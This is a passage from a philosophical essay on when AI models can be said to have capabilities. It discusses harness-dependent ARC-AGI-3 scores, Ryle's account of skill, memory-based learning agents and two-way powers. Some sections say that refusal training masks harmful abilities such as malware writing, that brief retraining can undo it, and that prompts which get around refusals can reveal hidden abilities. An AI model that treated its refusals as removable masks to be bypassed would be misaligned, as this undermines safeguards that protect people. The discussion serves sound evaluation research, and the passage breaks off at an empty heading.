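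Buijsman still holds that the output would have been different if the input had been different in certain ways. He thinks this counterfactual can be true without causation, much as the result of a calculation depends on the numbers in it. The easiest way to find out what a system would do with another input is to run it on that input. The computer's answer will match the abstract system's as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly.

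If a capability is only a pattern of inputs and outputs, then a mathematical function can have one. But it would be odd to call that pattern a disposition. A function's value for 24 + 34 is fixed at 58, just as the square of 3 is fixed at 9, and nobody thinks the squaring function is disposed to turn threes into nines. A disposition, understood as a causal power, requires something that an input can affect, and only a physical system can be affected in this way.

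"Claude can add" can be true even if "Claude" names something abstract. When people say that the Ford Model T can reach 40 miles an hour, they are talking about a design, which does not itself move. The claim is true because a car built to that design can go that fast when it is in working order. Similarly, a model can add if a working computer that runs it can add. Buijsman's proviso about bugs and malfunctions plays the same role as "in working order". If a faulty memory chip garbles every sum, that machine cannot add, but the model still can. This reading also explains how a model keeps its abilities while nobody is running it, and why it has only one set of abilities when thousands of computers run it at once.

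Giannotti, in *Is There a Metaphysically Robust Distinction Between Natural and Artificial Dispositions?*, argues that anyone who accepts natural powers such as charge and mass as genuine properties should accept artificial dispositions too. The argument bears on a machine's ability to answer legal questions, which a sceptic might still not count as a real property because people built the machine and decided what its outputs mean. Giannotti considers eight features that might separate natural from artificial dispositions and finds that none does so satisfactorily. One such feature is that natural powers can show themselves in many ways, but artificial dispositions can too. An aircraft's autopilot, for example, can change altitude, direction and engine power as conditions require.

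Another of the eight features is being intrinsic, which means depending only on the thing that has the power. A lock that opens for your card seems to lack this feature, because it relies on a list of registered cards, and an identical lock connected to a different list would stay shut. Giannotti replies that the disposition may belong to the whole access system, including the door and the list, and may well be intrinsic to that system. He adds that some philosophers think certain natural powers are not intrinsic either. His first reply applies equally well to AI, since a chatbot that can look up today's weather has that ability only together with its connection to a forecast.

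Giannotti admits that his argument by elimination cannot exclude a ninth feature he has not considered. The argument also gives only limited support to particular capability claims. It relies on David Lewis's idea that some properties mark real similarities between things better than others do, and Giannotti thinks that an artificial disposition, such as a fingerprint reader's, can do so to some degree. But not every phrase that follows "can" names such a property. Two models that can add probably share something that matters for other arithmetic, whereas two models that can score 62% on a mixed examination may have answered different sets of questions correctly. Even if running systems have genuine dispositions, someone still has to show that a given test measures one.

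### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves, and the score compares the number of moves with the number that people need. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, published results for GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's best score was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on the other.

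The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but there is a large gap at every setting:

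| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with maximum effort.

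Developers had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support it.

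On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if its attempts reliably succeed under some set of conditions. The 99.9% score is therefore better evidence of what Astra can do, and the failures behind the 62.7% score resemble the mistakes that Kevin, the vase expert, makes in a badly lit room. The adapter only preserves what the model has already worked out. If everyone had tested Astra only with the Standard harness, however, that harness would have counted as part of the model under Harding and Sharadin's rule about fixed features, and 62.7% would have been the best available measure of its ability.

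Under Voudouris and colleagues' approach, an evaluator could say that she tested two systems, each consisting of Astra and a harness, in which case neither score corrects the other. Or she could say that she tested one system and that the Standard harness made the task more demanding, because the model had to select what to write down.

The comparison with bad light has a weakness. Kevin has good eyesight whether or not the light is on, but Astra's core function has no memory from one request to the next. Under either harness, it can access only what the software puts back into its input, so the Standard harness does not disturb some natural state of the model. OpenAI's better argument for the other conditions is that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and deploys them that way in its own products. But ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should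 be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

These positions are compatible if they concern different abilities. Astra can play these games very efficiently when software preserves its reasoning. At maximum effort on the adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It is much worse at them when it has to rely on its own notes. The second ability is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra with a simple harness of its own.

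Comparisons between models make sense only if the evaluator treats the harness consistently. One widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had itself published the comparison, later explained that the lower figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a large improvement over Sol.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. Astra built small programs for each game, including a maze solver for a game with guards and patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the people it tested had no code interpreter. By the same reasoning, the 99.9% result belongs to the model and the adapter together, since the adapter is also software outside the core function. The adapter and the interpreter differ in degree. The adapter returns the model's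 own earlier work to it, while the interpreter carries out a search that the model has only specified. Similarly, we would say that someone who adds a column of figures on paper has done the sum herself, but hesitate to say so if she had used a calculator.

### Filters and refusals

Some background conditions are meant to stop a system from doing something. Harding and Sharadin imagine an output filter that blocks every harmful answer a model produces. They say the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers, which the filter masks, but lacks the ability in that deployment. Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but someone who tests the glass and box together is testing a different object.

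These descriptions are compatible because the filter masks the model's ability and is also a component of the product. A model can therefore be able to write malware even when the product containing it is not. But Voudouris and colleagues remark that a strong shake may break the glass inside its box, and real filters sometimes fail too.

A product could also contain something like a fink. Suppose it passes every request about explosives to a smaller model that knows little chemistry. The larger model could have answered, but the product replaces it when someone asks. Asking about explosives would then reveal only what the smaller model knows.

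Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the model's weights. Packing that masks a glass's fragility is outside the glass, and philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be inside the thing whose disposition it hides. A glassmaker who toughens a glass by heating it and cooling it quickly makes it less fragile rather than masking its fragility. Harding and Sharadin regard a retrained model as a new model, so one might say that the new model lacks the old one's ability.

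In practice, refusal training usually seems to mask a model's ability to give harmful answers rather than remove it. A little further training can undo the refusals, so whatever enabled the model to give those answers is presumably still there. Removing the ability would mean removing its basis too, perhaps by training the model until its weights no longer encoded the relevant chemistry. Someone would then have to teach it the chemistry again to restore the ability. A model that always refuses may look the same in either case, and more generally, tests can miss abilities that a system does not show.

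Harding and Sharadin treat having the same architecture and weights as equivalent to computing the same function, but different weights can compute the same function. Two models could give identical outputs for every possible input, including refusals to explain how to make a certain poison, even though one has the knowledge and never uses it while the other never had it. If a model is just its function, these are the same model, so we can't say that only one of them has a masked ability. To draw that distinction, we have to identify models by their weights and ask what those weights enable a running system to do.

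### Learning and having learned

When a model can do a task only after a little further training, the training may have revealed an ability the model already had or created a new one. Aristotle drew a related distinction in *On the Soul*. A person who has never studied grammar is capable of knowing it in the sense that humans can learn such things. Someone who has studied it is capable in a different sense, because she can use her knowledge whenever she wishes, if nothing prevents her. Similarly, a French speaker can still speak French in this second sense while asleep, whereas a baby can only learn to. Many models could learn many tasks with enough training, so capability claims would tell us very little if being able to learn a task counted as being able to do it.

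Harding and Sharadin suggest using the amount of computation needed for retraining as a rough measure of how hard an ability is to elicit. They also hold that adjusting an existing model differs only in degree from training a new one from the old weights. If so, there is no sharp line between revealing an ability and creating one.

The amount of training can also mislead about whether training created an ability or drew on one the model already had. Suppose a developer trains a model on 200 invented code words and their meanings. The training takes minutes, but it creates the ability to decode those words, because the model did not contain their meanings before. Suppose another model is trained on 200 worked sums with two-digit numbers and can then also add six-digit numbers. The training included no six-digit sums, so the model probably had much of the procedure already. How far the new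 performance goes beyond what the training supplied is therefore more informative than how long the training took.

Even this question does not settle every case. After a few Spanish lessons, an Italian speaker may understand sentences that the lessons did not contain. She did not know Spanish all along, but her Italian made it easy to learn. A model that learns quickly may likewise have started with only some of what the ability requires. For a regulator, how easy the training is may matter more than whether the model already had the ability. If an amateur could train a model in an hour to do something dangerous, releasing the weights is risky either way.

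### When the prompt contains the answer

Prompting may sometimes give a model a new ability rather than reveal an existing one, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose a model translates a language it has never encountered after someone puts a grammar and a dictionary in the prompt. If every prompt counts as a background condition, the model was able to translate that language all along. By Aristotle's distinction between being able to do something and being able to learn it, the model was at first only able to learn to translate the language, and it acquired the ability from the prompt.

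The worry is more serious when software works out each sum and puts the result in the prompt. If success under any conditions were enough for a capability, every model that can copy the result would be able to add and, with suitable software, to play chess or diagnose rare diseases.

Harding and Sharadin's requirement that the output be directed at the task is meant to exclude this kind of copying, but it does not exclude prompts that set out a method. Instructions for long addition might guide a model through sums it could not otherwise do, and its answers would change with the numbers, as the behavioural test requires. With enough steps, a prompt could take a model that knows nothing about chess through every calculation of a chess program, so such prompts are a problem even though people also follow instructions.

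An evaluator could instead fix the wording of the prompt before choosing the questions, so that she cannot tailor it to each one. This precaution is sensible, but it is not enough for small tasks. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a long prompt could list all their sums, though no prompt could list the sums of the roughly eight quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers.

Another restriction is to count only the conditions that will arise when people use the system. Harding and Sharadin adopt it for claims about a particular deployment. It excludes most planted answers, because users seldom ask for what they already know. But it is too narrow for claims about what a model can do in general. If a bizarre prompt that nobody has yet thought of would lead a model to write malware, the model already has that ability.

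The best restriction is probably to allow only prompts that someone could write without already having the answers. This excludes the software that works out the sums, but allows worked examples of other problems and strange ways of getting around a refusal. It makes capability claims relative to a person, because an expert can put more into a prompt than a beginner can. But this is an advantage when the claim is about malware, because it matters whether a model needs an expert's guidance to write it.

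Instructions for long addition satisfy this restriction, since a person can know the method without knowing the sum. If a model succeeds only with those instructions, an evaluator should say that it can add when given them. If a product always includes them, she could count them as part of the system and say that the product can add. The two descriptions lead to the same predictions about the product, but neither justifies saying that the model can add without the instructions.

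## Skills, habits and simple dispositions

Defenders of a middle position agree that abilities are dispositions, but they reject Vihvelin's claim that human capacities differ from a thermostat's only in complexity. They think some dispositions differ in kind, because their owners acquire them through practice and may go on revising them. With enough practice, for example, a child learning to add stops needing instructions, but a model that can add only when its prompt sets out the method needs them every time.

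### Ryle on habit and skill

Gilbert Ryle gave the classic statement of this position in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He began with the brittleness of glass and a smoker's habit of lighting his pipe in certain conditions, and called both "single-track" dispositions because they show themselves in nearly the same way each time. A skill can show itself in many ways. A good marksman, for example, allows for the wind, follows a moving target and can advise the person next to him. To find out whether his bull's-eye was luck, we have to consider all of this, including whether his later misses get closer to the centre.

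A disposition can show itself in many ways without being a skill. Ryle pointed out that even hardness has many manifestations, since a hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who bumps into it. The more important difference is that a skilled person keeps learning. Most adults walk along a pavement by habit, without minding their steps. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tries things out, avoids repeating her mistakes and keeps using any trick that works. Each habitual performance is "a replica of its predecessors", while each skilled one is "modified by its predecessors". Ryle thought that drill produces habits through repetition, as when recruits learn to slope arms. Training, which they need for map reading, uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement.

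The same action can come from habit or skill. In one of Ryle's examples, two boys give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, but one gives it by rote while thinking about cricket and the other works it out. Similarly, when a model may have memorised the test questions, evaluators can't tell from a correct answer alone whether the model worked it out.

Being modified by earlier performances has to mean changing in response to their success or failure, not just changing with use. The mountaineer's steps change according to whether her earlier ones succeeded. New leather shoes become more comfortable with each walk, but they have no skill and their changes don't depend on success or failure.

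### Abilities that need practice

The philosopher Victoria McGeer builds on Ryle's contrast in *Scaffolding Agency* (2018), which criticises the view that having a capacity is only a matter of how a person is structured at a given time. McGeer thinks this view obscures how much skills depend on practice and feedback, even though it can allow for capacities that come in degrees and change, as the fragility of a glass does. People who spoke a second language as children may have lost it by adulthood, whereas a glass stays fragile without any effort and takes work to make less so. Some skills also require feedback from other people. Speakers of a language, for example, have to keep adjusting to shared norms that change over time.

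In their 2023 chapter *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish object-centred dispositions, such as fragility, from agent-centred abilities, which include habits and skills. For them, the crucial difference is practice, in which an agent intentionally does something close to the target performance and adjusts it in response to feedback. Practice keeps habits stable but continually revises skills. Kasirzadeh and McGeer do not rely on the traditional idea that agents act while objects merely undergo things, because a dispositional account of an agent can include her tendency to form the beliefs and desires that lead her to act.

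Kasirzadeh and McGeer also use continual revision to solve a puzzle about skill. A good driver can cope with very many situations, and it is hard to believe that her brain already contains a suitable response to each of them. They argue that it does not have to, because she keeps adjusting as she drives.

### A copy that has never practised

Kasirzadeh and McGeer raise an objection to their own view. They accept that the mountaineer's abilities depend on her physical make-up, so an exact physical copy of her could cross the ice as well as she can, even though the copy has never climbed anything. Practice would then be just the way people happen to acquire skills, not part of what a skill is.

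They reply that abilities weaken with disuse. If a dog's owner stops giving it commands, the dog will eventually stop sitting when told to. They infer that, at least in living creatures, an ability cannot last without practice because the brain networks behind it need regular activation to stay intact.

That may be true, but it does not answer the objection, because a copy that has to practise to keep its skill could still have had the skill on its first day. Things that are not agents can also need regular use to keep their powers. A car battery goes flat if nobody drives the car, but nobody thinks the battery's power to start the engine is a habit or a skill.

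Ryle's emphasis on learning suggests a better reply, which is that a skill includes a disposition to change one's other dispositions in response to success and failure. This distinguishes skill from fragility without requiring any particular past. If the copy slipped on the ice, it would change its step just as the original mountaineer would, so it has the whole skill. But because the copy has this disposition from its first moment, the view that McGeer criticises can describe it, and Vihvelin could add it to her bundle. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a disposition to learn differs enough from fragility to count as another kind.

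### Programs that follow rules and programs that learn

Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply their classification to two types of AI system. One type is rule-based programs, which manipulate symbols according to instructions written by people. ELIZA, a 1966 program, imitated a psychotherapist by transforming the user's words in fixed ways. A chess program of this type may play well, but if an opponent finds a strategy that beats it, the strategy will work again in the next game. Kasirzadeh and McGeer conclude that such programs have only object-centred dispositions, which are as stable as the molecular structure of glass.

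A reinforcement learning system chooses actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Kasirzadeh and McGeer hold that such a system has something like an agent's abilities because it has to acquire them through feedback.

The type of program seems to be the wrong basis for this distinction. A rule-based chess program could record the openings it had lost with and avoid them, while a reinforcement learning program whose training had stopped would lose to the same strategy every time. The comparison with practice is also loose. Kasirzadeh and McGeer define practice as something that agents do intentionally, but in reinforcement learning "agent" is a technical term for whatever selects the actions. They remark that a rule-based program does not initiate its own programming, but a learning system does not usually initiate its own training either, since engineers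 choose the task and the reward. Still, a learning system's own successes and failures help determine what it becomes able to do.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer then compare the abilities of learning systems with those of people in four respects. The first is how they acquire abilities. People learn in varied, real situations, often from teachers who anticipate the usual mistakes. Simpler learning systems depend on their training data and may learn shortcuts from it. But engineers can copy a trained system to give other machines its abilities without training them, whereas a pianist's abilities can't be copied. The second is how they maintain abilities. The pianist has to keep practising, while a trained network keeps its abilities even when nobody uses it.

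On reliability, the third respect, Kasirzadeh and McGeer separate the strength of a disposition, or how likely it is to show itself in suitable conditions, from its robustness, or how wide the range of suitable conditions is. A dog that always obeys its owner but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition to sit on command that is not very robust. Machines avoid the mistakes people make when tired or distracted. However, a simpler learning system may fail after a slight change that would not trouble a person, and it is hard to predict which changes will cause this. Last, they compare adaptability. An experienced driver soon adjusts to another car or to driving on the other side of the road. Kasirzadeh and McGeer thought that machines were still far from matching this, although more advanced systems were beginning to apply what they had learned in one domain to another.

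They conclude that these abilities form a third, "blended" type. The label seems apt, since such an ability comes from feedback, as a pianist's does, but lasts without use, as fragility does. The four comparisons don't support a separate type equally well. Differences in reliability and adaptability are matters of degree, and newer systems have probably narrowed them. Copying and maintenance are better evidence, but they make the copy objection more pressing. Engineers routinely duplicate trained systems, which nobody can do with a mountaineer, and each duplicate can do what the original can without having practised. The reply that abilities get rusty doesn't help, because neither the original's abilities nor the duplicate's would fade.

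### Learning with frozen weights

Today's language models fit this scheme awkwardly. Developers train them partly by reinforcement, which by Kasirzadeh and McGeer's standard gives them something like agents' abilities, but usually freeze the weights afterwards. As Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem point out in *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent that resolves a difficult request today will have to work it out again when the same request arrives tomorrow. On its own, a model with frozen weights fails Ryle's test from one conversation to the next.

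If a user points out a model's mistake, the correction becomes part of the model's input and may improve its next answer in that conversation. GPT-6 Astra did much worse at puzzle games on the harness that did not preserve its earlier reasoning, which suggests that its later moves depended on that reasoning.

Developers can extend such learning across conversations by storing notes outside the model. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a proposal for agents of this kind, describes the arrangement as one in which the model stays the same and its behaviour changes because its memory changes. In simplified notation,

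*a*ₜ is drawn from *p*_θ(*a* | *s*ₜ, *M*ₜ), and *M*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ the action, *r*ₜ the feedback and *M*ₜ the stored notes. *U* is the procedure that updates the notes. The weights θ have no time index because they never change. The system may still act differently when the same situation comes up again, because *M* has changed.

*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called StepLearn that works this way. Suppose an agent shopping on a website picks a product that breaks one of the user's conditions. A smaller language model examines the failed step, writes a lesson, such as to check every condition before choosing another result, and predicts what following it should do. The agent can use the lesson at its next step. When the attempt ends, StepLearn withdraws the lesson and tests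 it during later attempts without showing it to the agent. Whenever the agent happens to take an action of the relevant type, StepLearn sets the lesson's prediction before seeing the result, then compares the two. If the prediction holds up in enough separate attempts, StepLearn gives the lesson back to the agent and keeps it available unless later evidence counts against it.

Zhao and colleagues gave the system five attempts at each of 155 browser tasks and 134 simulated household tasks. These are the average success rates over all attempts:

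| Model and tasks | No learning between attempts | StepLearn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, browser | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, household | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, browser | 25.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, household | 66.4% | 88.1% |

Some lessons must have helped with tasks that the agent had not tried before, because Zhao and colleagues report that StepLearn was already ahead of the other methods on first attempts in most of the four settings. Its advantage therefore did not come only from remembering what worked over five attempts at the same task. Giving GPT-5-mini its interaction history instead of lessons did not help either, as it succeeded on 45.8% of the browser tasks, slightly fewer than with no memory.

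StepLearn therefore seems to meet Ryle's condition. How its earlier performances went changes its later ones, and the lessons carry over to new tasks. But only the system as a whole meets the condition. The smaller model writes the lessons and fixed rules decide which to keep, so the model that acts does neither. In *From Player to Master* (2026), researchers divided the work further by using reinforcement to train one model to keep notes for another, whose weights they froze. The second model got better at poker from game to game. The note-keeper also helped a stronger player that had taken no part in its training.

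Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes memory software, tested agents on 97 banking tasks with simulated customers. Their agent wrote its own notes after each attempt. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as an agent without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also saw the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The second result is weaker evidence of skill, because the agent then retried the same task and may have been following a stored answer. Even so, it solved only 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory had never solved, so either its notes left something out or it failed to apply them.

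A model can also use another model's notes. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read notes from Claude Sonnet 5's runs, which is more like borrowing a guidebook than acquiring a skill. Ryle held that a boy who can recite the rules of chess but cannot make the right moves does not know how to play. A learner may start by reciting the rules to himself, but he soon follows them without thinking about them. A model with frozen weights never reaches that stage with a new rule, since it has to find and read the note each time. Yet Ryle also judged players by their moves on the board, and by that standard a system that plays better with its notes has become a better player.

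Frozen models also suggest that Ryle's condition is too strict. A language model can write programs, summarise contracts and answer questions that nobody has asked before, all with the same weights. Its performances are as varied as Ryle expected a skilled person's to be, even if it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. This weakens Kasirzadeh and McGeer's solution to the puzzle about the driver, because a fixed structure can evidently support a wide range of suitable responses, though adjustments within a conversation may account for some of them. Similarly, if an injury stopped a violinist from learning anything new but she could still sight-read unfamiliar music beautifully, she would surely still have her skill. Continuing to learn seems to be how people usually keep and extend a skill, but they can have a skill without it.

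Whether a system keeps learning still matters to anyone who tests it. An evaluator who tests a frozen model in January can expect similar results in June under the same conditions. But if the system has been adding to its notes since then, the January results may no longer describe it, so the evaluator should record which notes it had during the test.

### Learning and responsibility

Kasirzadeh and McGeer connect skill with responsibility. On Ryle's view, an intelligent person applies standards as well as satisfying them, by detecting and correcting her own lapses. Kasirzadeh and McGeer call her responsible in a basic sense, because she regulates her own performance by what she understands to be reasons for doing it one way rather than another.

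Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether a reinforcement learning system could be responsible in this basic sense. A program may improve at a game without understanding why one strategy beats another. But they find it plausible that the difference is one of degree, and that a system with sufficiently complex sensitivity to its circumstances would respond to reasons and so be responsible in the basic sense. Moral responsibility would also require it to respond to moral reasons, and they do not claim that any machine could. Some people would add that wrongdoers must be able to suffer for what they have done. Kasirzadeh and McGeer wonder whether we want wrongdoers to suffer mainly so that they will care more about others. If so, blame might achieve this in a machine without any suffering, though they doubt that this answer will satisfy everyone.

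McGeer argues in her earlier paper that blame helps people develop and keep the capacity to respond to moral reasons. If a user reproaches a chatbot with frozen weights and no stored notes, it may apologise and behave better for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation will start as if the user had said nothing. The complaint could have a lasting effect if the developer used it to train a later model or the system stored a note about it. But a note forbidding a certain remark could stop the chatbot from repeating it without helping the chatbot understand why the remark was wrong.

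## Rational powers and the will

Kasirzadeh and McGeer think of skills as a special kind of disposition, but even a special disposition shows itself when the right conditions arise. Philosophers in an older tradition think some human powers don't work like this. A doctor who has the skill, the drugs and a willing patient may treat him, do nothing, or poison him. These philosophers think no list of her dispositions could explain what she does, because it is up to her.

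### Fire and medicine

The idea that one power can serve opposite ends goes back to Plato, according to *Introduction* (2026), which opens a special issue of the journal *Philosophy*. In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that the person best able to lie about sums is someone who can do them. Someone bad at arithmetic who wanted to give wrong answers might give a right one by accident. For much the same reason, the answers of the imaginary model that always printed the correct sum plus one were evidence that it could add.

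In Book Theta of his *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguished non-rational powers, such as fire's power to heat, which can produce only one kind of effect, from rational powers, such as medicine, which can produce either health or disease. He thought a rational power involves knowing what something is, and that someone who knows this also knows what it is for that thing to be missing. One ancient commentator took health to be a proper balance of hot and wet elements in the body. On this view, disease is the lack of that balance, and a doctor who knows how to restore it also knows how to upset it.

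When fire is next to wax and nothing interferes, it has to heat the wax. If medical knowledge, which can produce both health and illness, worked in the same way, a patient would become healthy and ill at the same time as soon as the doctor met them. That is impossible, so something else must determine which effect occurs, and Aristotle says that it is "desire or choice".

This seems to distinguish the doctor from the fire. But Aristotle adds that someone who has a rational power, desires to use it and is in suitable circumstances must use it. That is close to Moore's view that a person can do something if she would do it were she to choose to. A defender of dispositional accounts could accept all of this and treat the desire as part of the stimulus. To resist this, defenders of the older tradition have to show that desire or choice is not just another condition of the same kind as the presence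 of a patient.

### A power to will

Later philosophers increasingly located the power to produce either of two outcomes in the will, and medieval writers argued about whether the will had to follow the intellect. Suppose Peter, out of fear, concludes that denying Christ is the best course, all things considered. Intellectualists such as Godfrey of Fontaines thought his will had to follow that judgement. Voluntarists such as John Duns Scotus thought he could still choose not to deny Christ, or make no choice at all. The will looks like a disposition on the intellectualist view, with the judgement as its stimulus and the choice as its manifestation, but not on the voluntarist view.

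The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid took the voluntarist idea further. In 1788 he described active power as "a quality in the cause which enables it to produce the effect" (quoted in Buckareff's *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*). He held that a power to produce an effect implies a power not to produce it, and that only a will could determine which of the two happens. A person exercises active power by willing. Fire has no will, so on Reid's view it has no active power and, strictly speaking, does not cause the wax to melt. On the same view, even reliable successes could not show that a computer had active power unless they also showed that it had a will.

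### Acting or refraining

The contemporary philosophers Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward argue that agents have two-way powers. In *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, Steward (2020) describes these as powers that an agent can either exercise or not at a given moment, even if everything up to that moment stays the same. For example, a man sitting in a chair can stand up now or remain seated, whereas water must dissolve copper sulphate when the conditions are right.

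Steward thinks that agents need not deliberate or consciously choose, and that many animals have two-way powers. She also thinks such powers are incompatible with determinism. Alvarez agrees that whenever we have the power to act we also have the power not to, but she has explored ways of reconciling this with determinism.

Two-way powers are attractive because dispositional accounts seem to leave out the agent's own part in acting. The new dispositionalists say what would happen if a man tried to stand up, but while he is deciding, the question is whether he will try. They can answer that his trying manifests further dispositions, which his beliefs and desires set off. In that case, his make-up and circumstances seem to settle whether he stands, unless it is a matter of chance. Steward argues that an agent has to settle something at the time of acting. On her view, if earlier causes had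 already settled everything, the agent would have nothing left to do, and his actions would merely happen.

The view also fits how we judge people who do not act. If a lump of sugar stayed solid in hot water, we would suspect that something was interfering or that it was not really sugar. If an accountant never embezzles, we neither conclude that she is unable to nor look for something stopping her. Harding and Sharadin deal with similar cases by discarding outputs that are not attempts. A defender of two-way powers would reply that this leaves out the most important thing about the accountant, which is that it is up to her whether to try.

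Steward also argues from timing. At noon the seated man has both the power to stand then and the power to stay seated then. If each power had to be exercised once its conditions were met, he would do both. She concludes that the conditions do not necessitate the exercise of either power. But a compatibilist can say that the conditions for standing include wanting, on balance, to stand, and that the man never wants, on balance, to do both at once. The argument therefore works only against someone who leaves such wants out of the conditions, and the case for two-way powers rests mainly on the idea that agents settle things.

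| | Disposition | Aristotle's rational power | Steward's two-way power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A stimulus, such as contact with water | Desire or choice, in suitable circumstances | None, since the agent settles whether to act |
| Outcomes possible in the same conditions | One, or several with set probabilities | Two contraries, until desire or choice settles which | Two, acting and not acting |
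| Role of reason | None needed | Provides knowledge of both contraries | Can influence the agent without necessitating the action, but is not essential |
| What failure to act shows | No stimulus, interference, an occasional miss or no disposition | No desire to act, or an obstacle | Perhaps only that the agent did not act |

### One power or two

Kim Frost has argued that a two-way power, to act or to refrain, may not be a special kind of power that only agents have. Philosophers usually distinguish powers by what they are powers to do. Someone who can cry on any day of the week does not have a seven-way power, because she would be doing the same thing each day. Frost asks whether acting and refraining also fall under a single description. If they do, the supposed two-way power is an ordinary one-way power; if not, it is two one-way powers, one to act and one to refrain.

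Frost's own solution relies on Aristotle's example of medicine. Healing and harming are different, but a single body of knowledge explains how to do both, so they can be exercises of one power. Frost must therefore give up the assumption that exercising a power always means doing what it is a power to do. For example, medicine may be the power to heal, but a doctor who poisons someone still exercises it.

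Steward doubts that the solution covers other kinds of knowledge. People can use French or chemistry for bad ends, but it is not clear what the contrary of French would be, in the way that disease is the contrary of health. (Plato's lying arithmetician suggests an answer for mathematics, where falsehood is the contrary of truth.) Steward accepts instead that agency has only one manifestation, which is acting. On her view, the two ways are ways things might go when someone has an opportunity to act, and there are exactly two because one is the negation of the other. Someone with an opportunity to sing may sing or not, but only singing exercises the power to sing.

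This answers Frost's objection, but it seems to give two-way powers to things that are not agents. An atom of radium may or may not emit a particle at noon, and if current physics is right, nothing beforehand determines which. Steward once accepted that radium therefore has a two-way power. She now thinks that it has a general power to emit particles but no power at noon to emit one at noon. Water does have the power at noon to dissolve salt at noon, because we can make this happen by adding salt. Nobody could make radium emit a particle at a chosen moment, so the timing is pure chance.

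That seems right about radium, but it raises a difficulty about people. On Steward's view, nothing we could do beforehand would guarantee that the seated man stands at noon either. She would say that the man, unlike the radium, settles the matter. But someone who suspects that an undetermined action is just another chance event will want to know what settling the matter involves, and Steward leaves that question to her earlier book.

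Steward also questions whether two things described by the same verb always have the same power. A doctor can cure malaria and so can a drug, but they may have different powers, because the doctor can decide not to. "Can" could still mean the same thing for both, since the difference may lie in what "cure" describes. "Deceive" might work the same way, describing both what a liar does and what a misleading road sign does.

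Steward uses the distinction to answer a well-known kind of example, named after Harry Frankfurt, which seems to show that people can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. Jones kills Smith of his own accord. If he had not, Black, who was watching, would have interfered with his brain to make him do it. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, yet he seems responsible. Steward replies that if Black had interfered, Jones would have killed Smith only in the sense that an axe kills someone. He could therefore have refrained from acting to kill Smith, and she thinks this is enough for him to be a candidate for responsibility.

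Steward and Frost draw on Aristotle, but Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, argues that Aristotle recognised neither kind of two-way power. Steward relies partly on a translation in which "the animal" does whichever of two things it desires decisively. She takes this as evidence that Aristotle had in mind a power, shared by people and other animals, to act or not act. Campbell points out that the Greek sentence mentions no animal and that the surrounding sentences are about those who have rational powers. This does not quite exclude other animals, since *Aristotle on μετὰ λόγου capacities and voluntary animal locomotion. Part two* disputes the usual view that only humans have such powers.

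Campbell argues against Frost that people exercise medical knowledge by thinking about health or disease. Knowledge alone does not move anyone to act, and Aristotle observes that people with medical knowledge are not always healing. A doctor heals a patient when she wants to, works out from her knowledge of health what would help him, and chooses to do it. Healing and harming therefore result from knowledge and desire together, and are not both exercises of a single power.

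If Campbell is right, Aristotle explained the doctor's freedom to heal or harm as a combination of powers, and Frost's objection is roughly that we can always give this kind of explanation. Modern defenders of two-way powers don't need Aristotle's support, but his account, read this way, is easier to apply to AI. A chatbot trained on chemistry may have information that would help someone make a medicine or a poison. Which one it helps with depends on the request and on its training, which play part of the role that desire plays in the doctor. We can say this without deciding whether the chatbot wants anything, just as Harding and Sharadin can call an output "directed at" a task without assuming that the model has a will.

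### Reasons and the will

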